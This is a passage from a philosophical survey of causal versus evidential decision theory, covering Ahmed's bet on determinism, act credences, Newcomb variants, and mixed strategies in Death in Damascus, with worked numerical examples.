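Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so f + b would have to be less than zero, which no probabilities can satisfy. The requirements conflict because an agent who stays confident of D whichever act it supposes must think H likely when it supposes raising its hand and unlikely when it supposes keeping it down, but an agent who takes the bonus in every case must treat H as unaffected by the act.

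Fusco replies that the agent need not have the same probabilities in both problems when it acts. The laws can be thought of as a predictor. The agent is sure that some laws predict its choice, and D is its leading candidate for those laws. As in *Death in Damascus*, the causal expectations can then depend on the agent's *act credences*, the probabilities it assigns to performing each act.

Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. If she is 75% sure of staying, the causal expectation is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. On a standard model of deliberation, due to Skyrms, she becomes surer of staying and stays. If she instead faces a Newcomb problem, in which going to Secaucus earns an extra $5 whatever the forecast was, she starts from the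 same 75% but decides to go and becomes sure of going. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both of its verdicts, but she acts on a different set in each problem.

If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping the hand down dominates only if t is greater than k. With a bonus of $1,000, an agent offered $100 for a correct answer about D should take the bonus, but an agent offered $2,000 may raise its hand without violating CDT.

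The reply removes the contradiction, but shifting act credences do not produce both verdicts by themselves. Take an agent who is 95% confident of D and has become sure of raising its hand in the first problem. Nearly all its probability is on D and H together, so when it supposes keeping the hand down, it must give up one of them. If it always gives up D, then a denial of D would have been true, and affirming D looks no better than denying it. So it must sometimes give up H. In the second problem, the agent becomes sure of keeping its hand down, and nearly all its probability is on D without H. If it supposes raising the hand and keeps D, then H becomes true, the agent gets the large prize, and the bonus looks too small to be worth taking. So it must give up D. The agent therefore has to hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. Fusco thinks that a causal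 theorist can give practical advice without saying whether the past or the laws would have been different. That seems right for the woman in Hoboken, but not for these two problems.

James Joyce, another defender of CDT, takes a harder line in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He argues that if D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible and there is no real decision to make, so the agent should choose as if D were false. Kment responds with another bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, someone almost certain of determinism should ignore that possibility and bet against it to win $1. It is also unclear how Joyce's rule applies to an agent who is completely certain of determinism, since ignoring that possibility leaves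 nothing to reason about.

### News about the outcome

In Ahmed's bet, determinism gives the agent information that links its act to something it cannot influence. An oracle who reports the future can provide the same kind of information without any assumption about the laws of nature. Stern calls a decision "exotic" when the agent has evidence about the outcome of its choice, and argues that the do-operator is not enough by itself in such cases.

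One of Stern's examples, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, concerns a burglar who will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. You see in a crystal ball that your door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt a little. If you don't, the fallen door is strong evidence of a burglary, but if you do, the kick explains the fallen door and the probability of a burglary drops to 1 in 1,000. The kick has no influence on which house the burglar picks, yet treating it as an intervention does not remove this correlation, because the correlation comes from learning about a common effect of the kick and the burglary, not from a common cause.

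Stern's remedy is to update on an intervention that brings about the evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. You reason as if something unconnected with you or the burglar had broken the door. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether you kick or not, so you have no reason to hurt your foot. Stern doesn't think you should believe this story about the door. He justifies the rule with a conception of choice that he finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, on which people who are deliberating must treat their choice as irrelevant to whatever they regard as settled. He concedes that the rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, and that someone could use this to argue against CDT.

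In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow thinks no new rule is needed. Some of the troublesome cases, he says, pose no problem, some are problems for theories of supposition, and some are old problems for CDT in a new form.

The first group includes a case with the same structure as Ahmed's bet. Santa has put a toy in one of two presents, yours or your sister's, and coal in the other. You may put a decorative sticker on either, and an oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Under Hitchcock's version of the interventionist theory, in which you first suppose the act and then update on the news, you should put the sticker on your own present. A follower of CDT is indifferent, and Gallow thinks this is correct. Your choice affects what you should believe about where the toy is, but not who gets it. Gallow thinks paying to choose where the sticker goes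 would be as wasteful as giving up Oliver's $60.

A coin toss belongs to the second group. A bet costs $50 and returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle has told you that it will land tails. If "what would happen if I bet" refers to the chances before the toss, betting has an expected value of $25 whatever the oracle says, so you take a bet you know you will lose. Gallow blames that interpretation. The toss does not depend on whether you bet, so you should hold its result fixed as well as its chances. You would then be certain to lose $50 by betting, so a follower of CDT declines.

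For the third group, Gallow imagines a choice between flipping two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and flipping it wins and loses nothing. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. If you flip black, you lose $90. If you flip white, the prediction was about the white coin, so flipping black would still have been worth $30 on average. So if c is your credence that you will flip black, the causal expectation of flipping black is 30 − 120c dollars. Black looks better than white when c is below a quarter and worse when it is above. *Death in Damascus* has the same instability.

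Gallow also objects that Stern's rule holds too much fixed. Suppose you may take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you treat this as settled whatever you do, taking the $1 looks just as good as taking the $100. The objection is serious, and Gallow's own rule handles the burglar more simply. You update on the fallen door in the normal way, then hold fixed the burglar's choice of house because it does not depend on your kick, so kicking gains you nothing and hurts your foot. But when applied to P, the same rule again has the follower of CDT raise its arm in Ahmed's bet.

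### Leaving out what cannot happen

Kment thinks the follower of CDT is wrong to raise its arm, and traces the mistake to what the theory lets an agent suppose. Kment calls a fact "unaffected" if it is not an effect of the agent's decision. The past and the laws are unaffected, and so is the law-based connection in Ahmed's bet between a raised arm and the falsity of P. If the agent is certain of an unaffected fact, it should stay certain of it whichever act it supposes. It should therefore be certain that P is false and that it will lose $1 when it supposes that it raises its arm, and certain of winning $1 when it supposes that it keeps its arm down.

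The general theory tells agents to evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. Call an act *possible* if they do, and call the choice *determined* if they permit only one act. Then

value of a = P(determined | a is possible) × conditional expectation of a, if determined
+ P(not determined | a is possible) × causal expectation of a, if not determined.

The agent follows EDT to the extent that it thinks the past and the laws of nature determine its choice, and CDT otherwise.

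This has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time and an agent who thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If the agent is certain that its choice is determined, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If it is certain that its choice is not determined, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Critics complain that the values jump, since an agent who believes that the past gave its choice a 99.99% chance takes two boxes, but takes one if it believes that the past fully determined the choice. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because the probabilities conditional on each act's being possible jump at the same point.

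Two-boxers face a worse consequence when the agent is uncertain whether its choice is determined. Suppose it also thinks it is equally likely to choose either option. With these figures, the formula favours one-boxing once the agent's credence in determination exceeds about 0.2%, because one-boxing gains $979,000 if the choice is determined and costs only $1,000 if it isn't. Few people can rule out determinism with that much confidence. Kment accepts that the unrestricted dominance principle must be given up, and replaces it with one that applies only when each state's probability is the same whichever act is assumed to be possible.

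Sandgren and Williamson hoped to keep two-boxing. On their *selective* causal decision theory, as Kment describes it, an agent evaluating an act ignores any outcome that the agent is certain would violate the laws, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In Ahmed's bet, the agent ignores winning $10 with the arm up and losing $10 with the arm down, so raising the arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the laws permit every outcome, so the agent ignores none of them and takes both boxes.

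Kment objects that the selective theory removes whole outcomes when it should remove impossible ways of reaching them. Suppose somebody tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads yesterday, and the agent has not learned the result. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without breaking a law, so the theory removes no outcomes. If p is the agent's probability that P is true, raising the arm has a value of 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down has a value of 0.6p, so the agent raises its arm. But P is false if the agent raises its arm and true if it keeps it down. Raising the arm therefore wins only on heads, with a probability of 40%, while keeping it down wins on tails, with a probability of 60%.

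The selective theory also fails in Ahmed's related bet on whether a deterministic theory is true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer further repairs for this case, one of which is to deny that the bet poses a genuine decision. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the selective theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and allows believers in determinism to deliberate, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. This doubt seems well founded. If an agent is certain that the laws exclude a mistaken forecast, the selective rule excludes the possibility of an empty box when the agent evaluates one-boxing and of a full box when the agent evaluates two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

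### The price of each answer

Applied to Ahmed's original bet, these views divide as follows.

| View | Choice and result | What its user has to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis: the past stays fixed and a small miracle occurs | Raise the arm, lose $1 | Payoffs that the agent knows cannot happen count in the decision |
| Dorr: the laws stay fixed and the past would have differed | Keep it down, win $1 | A loss when the bet is about the actual past instead |
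| Fusco: act credences move during deliberation | Raise the arm, lose $1 | The $9 advantage is the same at every act credence |
| Stern: a chooser treats the choice as independent of what is settled | Raise the arm, lose $1 | The agent sets its belief in determinism aside while it deliberates |
| Gallow: whatever does not depend on the act stays fixed | Raise the arm, lose $1 | The appeal of keeping the arm down is an illusion of control over the past |
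| Kment: only acts that the unaffected facts permit count | Keep it down, win $1 | One-boxing, unless determination is very improbable |
| Sandgren and Williamson: outcomes that would break a law drop out | Keep it down, win $1 | The worse side of the bet with the coin |

The agent had to take one of the two bets, so its $1 loss is not yet exploitation. Suppose it may also keep its arm down and refuse to bet, for $0. P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so p is the agent's credence that it will not raise its arm. Raising the arm still has a causal expectation of 11p − 1, which is above zero whenever p is more than 1/11. The agent therefore prefers the losing bet to refusing if it is less than 10/11 sure that it will raise its arm, and prefers to refuse if it is surer than that. Whether a bookmaker can collect the dollar depends on what the agent believes about its own choice.

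## What probability an agent should give its own choice

An agent that follows CDT cannot compare taking Ahmed's losing bet with refusing it until it estimates how likely it is to raise its arm. The causal formula requires a value for P(K) but includes no rule for how the agent should get it. Philosophers have proposed several sources, and some deny that a deliberating agent can have this probability.

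### From the choice to the forecast

Pruss (2025) describes a game in which a predictor has put $100 in one of two boxes, A or B, choosing the one it expected the agent to take. Suppose that the predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever box the agent takes. By the law of total probability,

P(forecast A) = P(take A) × P(forecast A | take A) + P(take B) × P(forecast A | take B).

If q is the agent's credence that it will take A, then P(forecast A) = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q. When q is 0.75, the probability that the money is in A is 0.725, so the causal expectations are $72.50 for A and $27.50 for B. The conditional expectation is $95 for either box, whatever q is.

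If taking A carries a $10 fee, EDT recommends B, which has an expected value of $95 against $85 for A. But Pruss points out that an agent who follows CDT and expects to take A should still take it. With the figures above, A is worth $62.50 after the fee and B $27.50. The agent pays $10 for a box that is no better than the free one, only because it already expected to choose that box. It pays whenever q is above 5/9.

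Solving the equation for q gives q = (P(forecast A) − 0.05) / 0.9. An agent that puts the probability of an A forecast at 0.725 is therefore committed to an act credence of 0.75, whether or not it has thought about what it will do. A CDT agent needs at least one of these numbers unless it ranks the options the same way for every value of P(K), as it does for boxes L and M.

### Having no act credences

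Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that, while deliberating, an agent should have no credence about which act it will choose. An onlooker may think it 75% likely that the agent will take A, and the agent may have thought so yesterday, but in Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The agent must also give up any probability for the predictor's forecast, since that would imply a credence about its own act. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi accepts this consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. If so, we can learn nothing about CDT from bets that need a predictor, but CDT's defenders also can't use the cases that were meant to show its advantage over EDT.

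Levi denies that an agent has credences about the acts it is choosing between, because such credences would leave principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. If an agent prefers act a to act b, and somebody offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it does a, it can buy the ticket and then do a. So it should be willing to pay anything up to $10. If the price it would pay measures its credence, it must be certain that it will do a. Levi also holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain not to do it. So b is not an option, and the agent has only the best act to choose from.

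Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that $10 is what the agent would pay for the ticket together with the act, not necessarily for the ticket alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that the agent controls both the purchase and the act, so it has no room for such doubts. An agent that wonders whether it will do *a* after buying the ticket is predicting its act instead of deliberating about it.

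Levi seems right about what the agent would pay, but the price may be a bad measure of belief. Offering the ticket gives the agent a new reason to do a, which changes the credence the offer was supposed to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Rabinowicz concludes that the link between credences and betting prices is looser than Levi assumes. In his reply, Levi grants that his argument depends on that link, and that an agent could have act credences without being incoherent. His remaining objection is that these credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

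Spohn makes the same complaint, that an agent picks the act it likes best however probable that act is. This is true of boxes L and M but false of boxes A and B for a follower of CDT, because how much the agent likes A depends on q. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about *Death in Damascus*, where leaning towards one city makes the other look safer. He adds that starting to deliberate gives the agent no evidence against a credence it already held, so it is hard to see why the agent should drop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argues that CDT does not need act credences but that deliberators may have them. The causal formula contains none, but assigning P(K) for boxes A and B also fixes q.

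Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) attacks the thesis more broadly. Liu and Price discuss one of his cases in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). You know a great deal about somebody's situation and have formed credences about what that person will choose, and then you discover that the person is you. Hájek finds it odd that your credences should then vanish, especially since you usually have better evidence about your own choice than onlookers do.

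Liu and Price answer that people often lack credences for a while. Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, and she is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% sure, although she may remember the figure. They think the dispute is partly about whether to call such a leftover figure a credence. This describes Marple well, but it doesn't help a follower of CDT in front of boxes A and B. Marple can wait until she has finished thinking, but the agent with the boxes needs a value for P(K) to finish deliberating, so it has to use some figure in the meantime.

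### Treating the choice as independent of the past

Some philosophers let the agent assign probabilities to the forecast but say that, while deliberating, it should not treat its choice as evidence about the past. In his lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. Two propositions are causally independent if the truth of one has no influence on the other, and probabilistically independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A sealed forecast is causally independent of the choice. If the agent must also treat the forecast and choice as probabilistically independent, its conditional and causal expectations are the same, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

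Ahmed discusses this requirement in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and rejects it. Schwarz reports in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the best argument Ahmed finds for it is that, for someone deliberating, "what will I do?" is the same question as "what should I do?", so anything relevant to one must be relevant to the other. But a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble tonight may know that she has often given in before. Her record is no reason to gamble, so it has no bearing on what she should do. If the two questions were the same, it would have no bearing on what she will do either.

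Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. The gambler's record should not affect her answer if she is stating an intention, but it can still be evidence for a prediction. Schwarz is unsure about this and thinks that the equivalence fails anyway. When she starts to deliberate, her past obviously bears on what she will do, whatever she ought to do. The questions of what she will do and what she ought to do come closer together once she has decided, but even then they can have different answers if she doubts her own rationality. Schwarz also thinks the example is not relevant, because Newcomb's problem involves a hypothesis about the past rather than a known record. The hypothesis that a reliable predictor forecast one-boxing makes it likely that the agent will take one box, without giving the agent any reason to do so.

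The gambler's case does suggest a weaker principle, Joyce's *evidential autonomy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence about them. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends a similar view, on which people are entitled by default to conclude directly from their reasons for an act that they will do it. This entitlement has limits, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation. But even if the gambler may set her record aside and expect to stay at home, changing her act credence in this way gives her no reason to think a predictor's forecast of her evening is less reliable. In the game with boxes A and B, autonomy gives the agent some freedom in setting q, but her calculation must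 still include the predictor's 95% accuracy.

### Credences from before the choice

The simplest source of P(K) is the agent's beliefs before it began to deliberate. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* shows how this can produce the right act with the wrong expectation. In its example, a parasite makes people fonder of cats, and someone with a 10% chance of carrying it is deciding whether to pet a cat known to be free of it. Being healthy is worth $100, being infected is worth nothing, and petting the cat adds $1. Among people who pet the cat, 20% are infected. Using the initial 10%, the causal expectations are $91 for petting and $90 for not petting. Petting is the right choice for a follower of CDT, but people who pet the cat average only $81.

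An error of this kind can cost money when a second decision depends on it. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* adds a tax to Newcomb's problem. The tax takes half of the agent's winnings unless the agent pays a $900 fee. The agent presses one of four buttons, and each button determines both how many boxes it takes and whether it pays the fee. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes leaves the agent with half of $1,001,000, or $500,500, without the fee, and $1,001,000 − $900 = $1,000,100 with it.

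In the general population, two people in three take only the opaque box. If the agent uses that figure as the probability that it will do the same, and the predictor almost never errs, it should give a probability of about two-thirds that the box is full. The last column of the table instead uses 1 in 10,000, which is the right probability for someone who takes both boxes if the predictor is wrong about one such person in 10,000.

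| Button | Box full | Box empty | Causal expectation, P(full) = 2/3 | Causal expectation, P(full) = 1/10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W: both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 | $333,833 | $550 |
| X: opaque box only, no fee | $500,000 | $0 | $333,333 | $50 |
| Y: both boxes, fee | $1,000,100 | $100 | $666,767 | $200 |
| Z: opaque box only, fee | $999,100 | −$900 | $665,767 | −$800 |

At a probability of two-thirds, the agent presses Y. But pressing Y means taking both boxes, so the predictor has almost certainly left the opaque one empty. In that case, the agent has paid $900 to avoid a $500 tax on the $1,000 in the other box, and it leaves with $100 when it could have had $500.

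The agent can avoid the mistake by thinking about its own choice first. W is better than X by $500 and Y is better than Z by $1,000, whether or not the box is full. So an agent that follows CDT can tell, before deciding about the fee, that it will take both boxes. It should then lower the probability of a full box from two-thirds to 1 in 10,000. W now has the highest causal expectation. Pressing W also means taking both boxes, so the agent learns nothing more about the forecast from pressing it and has no reason to change its mind again.

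The example works only if the predictor is extremely accurate. If p is the probability that the box is full, Y is worth 500,000p − 400 dollars more than W, so paying the fee is a mistake only when p is below 0.0008. If the predictor is wrong about one two-boxer in a hundred, p is 0.01 after the update. Y is then worth $10,100 and W $5,500, so the agent should pay. The starting figure is also odd, because an agent that knows it follows CDT has little reason to think it is as likely to take one box as a member of the general public.

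### Credences at the moment of choice

An agent that updates on its own decision still follows CDT, because it uses the same updated probabilities for the act it has chosen and the acts it has rejected. Once the person with the cat has decided to pet it, the causal expectations are $81 for petting and $80 for not petting. EDT compares the $81 with $90, the average for people who don't pet the cat, and recommends not petting it.

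This distinction matters for several objections to CDT. Andy Egan imagines an assassin deciding whether to shoot, who knows that shooting is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. If he starts out confident that he has no lesion, his initial credences favor shooting, which Egan takes as an objection to CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the case is a problem only for versions of CDT that ignore the evidence that taking an option would provide. The four-button objection fails in the same way, because a follower of CDT who updates before choosing doesn't pay the fee.

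Schwarz makes a similar reply to Ahmed about a two-stage bet called Psycho Insurance. Ahmed argues that an agent that follows CDT is certain to lose 50 cents on the bet if it thinks the predictor probably expected it to press a certain button. Schwarz asks whether the agent has this credence at the start of deliberation or at the end. An agent might start with a credence of 0.7, but if it comes to see that not pressing is better, it should also become confident that the predictor expected it not to press. An objection that relies on the 0.7 therefore applies only to agents that never revise it.

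An agent that updates its credences can still pay a fee it could have avoided. In the example of boxes A and B, with the $10 fee for A, an agent that starts 75% sure of taking A finds A better and becomes surer of taking it. Once it is certain, A is worth $85 after the fee and B is worth $5, so it pays. An agent that starts at even odds values A at $40 and B at $50, so it moves towards B and avoids the fee. Both decisions are *equilibria*, meaning that each looks best to an agent that has made it. A version of CDT that accepts any equilibrium allows the agent to pay the fee, while a version that accepts only the best one requires B. The fee is therefore grounds for objecting to the permissive version, even if the agent uses up-to-date credences.

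An objection to CDT itself must hold for every set of credences that the theory allows an agent to have when it chooses. Ahmed's original bet meets this condition, because the $9 advantage of raising the arm doesn't depend on the agent's credences. The case is less clear when the agent may also refuse. An agent sure that it will raise its arm prefers to refuse, and an agent sure that it will refuse prefers to raise its arm. Like the man in Damascus, the agent can keep updating its credences without ever reaching a choice that still looks best once made.

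## Mixed strategies and the probability of surviving Death in Damascus

The man in Damascus cannot settle on a city, because each city looks more dangerous the more he leans towards it. A few numbers show where the leaning stops. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, let travel be free, and suppose that Death's appointment book is right 99% of the time, whichever city the traveller ends up in. If q is the traveller's act credence for going to Aleppo, then

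P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q.

At even odds between the cities, his causal probability of surviving is 0.5, and his conditional probability is 0.01. With survival worth 10, each city has a causal expectation of 10 × 0.5 = 5 and a conditional expectation of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

### The traveller's chance of survival

Suppose now that the journey costs 1. The causal expectations become

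go to Aleppo: 10 × (0.99 − 0.98q) − 1 = 8.9 − 9.8q

stay in Damascus: 10 × (0.01 + 0.98q) = 0.1 + 9.8q.

The two expected utilities are equal when q = 8.8/19.6, or about 0.449, which makes the probability that Death is in Aleppo 0.45. Aleppo has to be a little safer than Damascus to make up for the fare, and the traveller can think it safer only if he is a little more likely to stay in Damascus.

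| | Go to Aleppo | Stay in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of survival under do() | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Causal expectation | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chance of survival conditional on the act | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Conditional expectation | −0.9 | 0.1 |

A follower of EDT stays in Damascus and saves the fare. A follower of CDT is indifferent. To find out how likely the traveller thinks he is to survive, list the four things that can happen, with the probabilities he gives them:

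| Traveller | Death | Probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleppo | Aleppo | 0.4445 | dies |
| Aleppo | Damascus | 0.0045 | survives |
| Damascus | Damascus | 0.5455 | dies |
| Damascus | Aleppo | 0.0055 | survives |

The traveller survives in two of the rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.01 for any value of q. So his probability of surviving is 0.01, and he should give that figure if a life insurer asks.

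The 0.55 under do(Aleppo) is the probability that Death is in Damascus, the sum of the second and third rows. Nearly all of it comes from the third row, where the traveller is also in Damascus and dies there. He can therefore be almost sure that he will die and still think that going to Aleppo would give him a better than even chance of surviving, because he may well stay in Damascus. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes the agent in the free version of the problem as facing a 50% probability of dying "given either decision". That is true if "given" means do(), but the ordinary conditional probability of dying is 99% for either decision. Abram Demski, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses side bets on survival to exploit the difference between the do() probability and the conditional probability.

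### How deliberation moves

An option is *ratifiable* if, when we suppose that the agent will choose it, no alternative has a higher causal expectation. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he used it to make EDT agree with CDT in problems like Newcomb's. Harper (1986) defends the causal definition used here in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*. Neither city is ratifiable. If the traveller supposes that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus has the higher expectation, at 9.9 compared with −0.9. If he supposes that he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo has the higher expectation, at 8.9 compared with 0.1.

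A ratifiable decision is an equilibrium. A state of indecision can also be an equilibrium if it still looks best to an agent who is in it. A credence of 0.449 for Aleppo seems to qualify, because the traveller then has no reason to prefer either city.

Brian Skyrms worked out how an agent might reach such a point. The agent compares each act's causal expectation with the average for all the acts, weighted by its act credences. An act's gain is the amount by which it beats the average, or zero if it doesn't. In one version of the rule, which Harper reports,

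new credence in a = (k × old credence in a + gain of a) / (k + sum of all gains),

where k is a measure of caution. A large k makes for small steps. Take k = 10 and a traveller who starts out 60% sure of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is worth 3.02 to him, Damascus 5.98, and the average is 4.20, so Damascus has a gain of 1.78. His credence in Aleppo falls to 0.51. He revises his opinion about where Death is, recalculates, and falls to 0.48 and then 0.47, with smaller and smaller steps towards 0.449.

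This describes a process, but it doesn't explain why a rational agent should go through it. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) gives a reason, using Andy Egan's case of an assassin who may have a brain lesion. In Joyce's version, 20% of people have the lesion. Of those, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss. Only 10% of the others can shoot, and they always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. At first, shooting has a causal expectation of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it looks like the better act. Yet the assassin thinks he is only 24% likely to shoot.

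Joyce argues that nobody who feels free to do what he thinks best can stop deliberating there. Once the assassin notices that shooting looks better, he should become more confident that he will shoot. Two in three of those who shoot have the lesion, so he should also become more worried about his aim. Shooting loses its advantage when the probability of a lesion reaches a quarter, which happens when his credence that he will shoot reaches 9/28, or about 0.32. Joyce compares someone who shoots on the strength of the original 20% to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one lying face down in front of her. On this view, CDT allows agents to act on their expectations only when those expectations reflect all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause.

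Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, reaches similar credences but starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, which he names after the singer Edith Piaf. Joyce rejects the maxim. He thinks the assassin may rationally do something he knows he will regret, because in this case he will regret whatever he does.

Theorists also disagree about what the traveller may do once his credences stop changing. Harper thinks that the traveller has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device" and that the mixture is his choice. Joyce thinks that the traveller may pick either city, since both have the highest causal expectation. Arntzenius thinks that decision theory evaluates only the credences an agent ends up with, so it doesn't evaluate either journey, and he admits that this is odd for a theory of decision. Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory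 and Decision Instability* defends a simpler version of causal decision theory. As Gallow describes Armendt's view, an option is permissible at a time if it has the highest causal expectation at that time, whether or not deliberation has finished.

### Three meanings of "mixed strategy"

In these papers, a mixture of acts can be a random device, a state of indecision or an observer's uncertainty. The benefit to the traveller depends on which kind of mixture he has and how much of it Death can foresee.

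The traveller can choose a city directly, or he can choose a mixed act, in which he tosses a coin or rolls a die and goes to the city that the result determines. If Death foresees only that he will toss a fair coin, the traveller has an even chance of survival wherever Death waits. If Death also foresees how the coin lands, the chance is 0.01 again.

The best setting for such a device need not match the credence at which deliberation stops. With the fare at 1, a device that picks Aleppo half the time averages 4.5 whichever city Death is in. If the device instead picks Aleppo with probability 0.449, a Death who knows this can wait in Damascus and reduce the average to about 4.04. Harper gives one half for both the best setting and the stopping credence in a variant where staying lets the man visit his mother, which is worth 5 on a scale where death is worth −100. One half is right for the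 device, but a man who trusts Death's forecasts would stop deliberating when his credence that Death is in Damascus is near 0.525, because only at 0.525 do the two cities look equally good.

A state of indecision involves no chance device. Deliberation ends without a decision, and a whim or a deadline determines the act. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, treats indecision as a real state of mind that causes one act or another, with chances that match the agent's inclinations. Here too, Death may foresee only the state, or he may foresee the resulting act. Harper allows the chance device to be internal or external, and assumes that Death can tell which mixture an agent will adopt but not how it will turn out. His solution depends on this assumption, which also changes the story, since Death's book can no longer be right 99% of the time about travellers who stay undecided.

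The probabilities may also describe only someone's ignorance. A friend can put the traveller's chance of leaving at 0.449 even if nothing random is happening and the traveller was always going to Aleppo. Arntzenius's mixed decisions are of this kind, except that the agent is uncertain about his own act. To make a mixed decision is just to end rational deliberation with particular credences about which act one will perform. Arntzenius objects to treating mixed decisions as random devices because people seldom have such a device in their heads, and because one with an adjustable dial would add infinitely many acts to the problem. On his reading, the traveller's uncertainty doesn't protect the traveller, because a Death who is right 99% of the time knows more than the traveller does.

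| What the mixture is | Survival if Death foresees only the mixture | Survival if Death foresees the act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fair random device | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A state of indecision at 0.449 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| An observer's credence of 0.449 | ruled out by Death's accuracy | 0.01 |

The 0.495 is the weighted average of the two do() figures, 0.449 × 0.55 + 0.551 × 0.45, assuming that whatever breaks the tie is independent of Death's location.

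### What a mixture is worth

Skyrms's rule depends on the same assumption, because it values a state of indecision at the average of the acts' causal expectations. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that this average is wrong whenever the predictor can foresee the act itself.

The mistake is easiest to see in a bet about pets. An animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with even odds. Betting $100 that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would betting $100 that he is a dog. A friend proposes that you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Averaging the expected values of the two fair bets gives zero, but you are certain to lose $100 because Tim is always the same species as Tom.

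The undecided traveller is in the same position if Death can foresee how the traveller's indecision will resolve. Whatever inclines him towards Aleppo is also a sign that Death is there. The average of the causal expectations is 4.5, but his real prospect is a 1% chance of survival and a 44.9% chance of paying the fare, which is worth 0.1 − 0.449, or about −0.35. Setting out for Aleppo and resolving to stay both look 4.85 better than that, so the state at which Skyrms's process stops is not an equilibrium.

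Plommer proves this for a large class of cases. Write U(b | a) for the causal expectation of b on the supposition that the agent will do a. Let m be a mixture that gives act a the probability p and act b the rest, and suppose that the predictor is equally accurate whether or not the act comes from a mixture. Then

U(m | m) = p × U(a | a) + (1 − p) × U(b | b)

U(a | m) = p × U(a | a) + (1 − p) × U(a | b).

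The top line minus the bottom line is (1 − p) × [U(b | b) − U(a | b)]. This is negative if a looks better than b to an agent who is about to do b. So if neither of two acts is ratifiable, no mixture of them is either.

Changing the odds of the mixture doesn't help. In one of Plommer's games, a host who makes no mistakes puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the player will not open, and box A carries a $10 bonus. If the player opens box A with probability 11/20, each box has a causal expectation of $55, but the mixture is worth only $5.50. Moving from a probability p to another probability r is worth 10r + 100 × |r − p| dollars, assuming that making an act more probable never stops the player from doing it when they would have done it anyway. This value is always highest at r = 0 or r = 1, so the most tempting alternative to a mixture is to open one box for certain.

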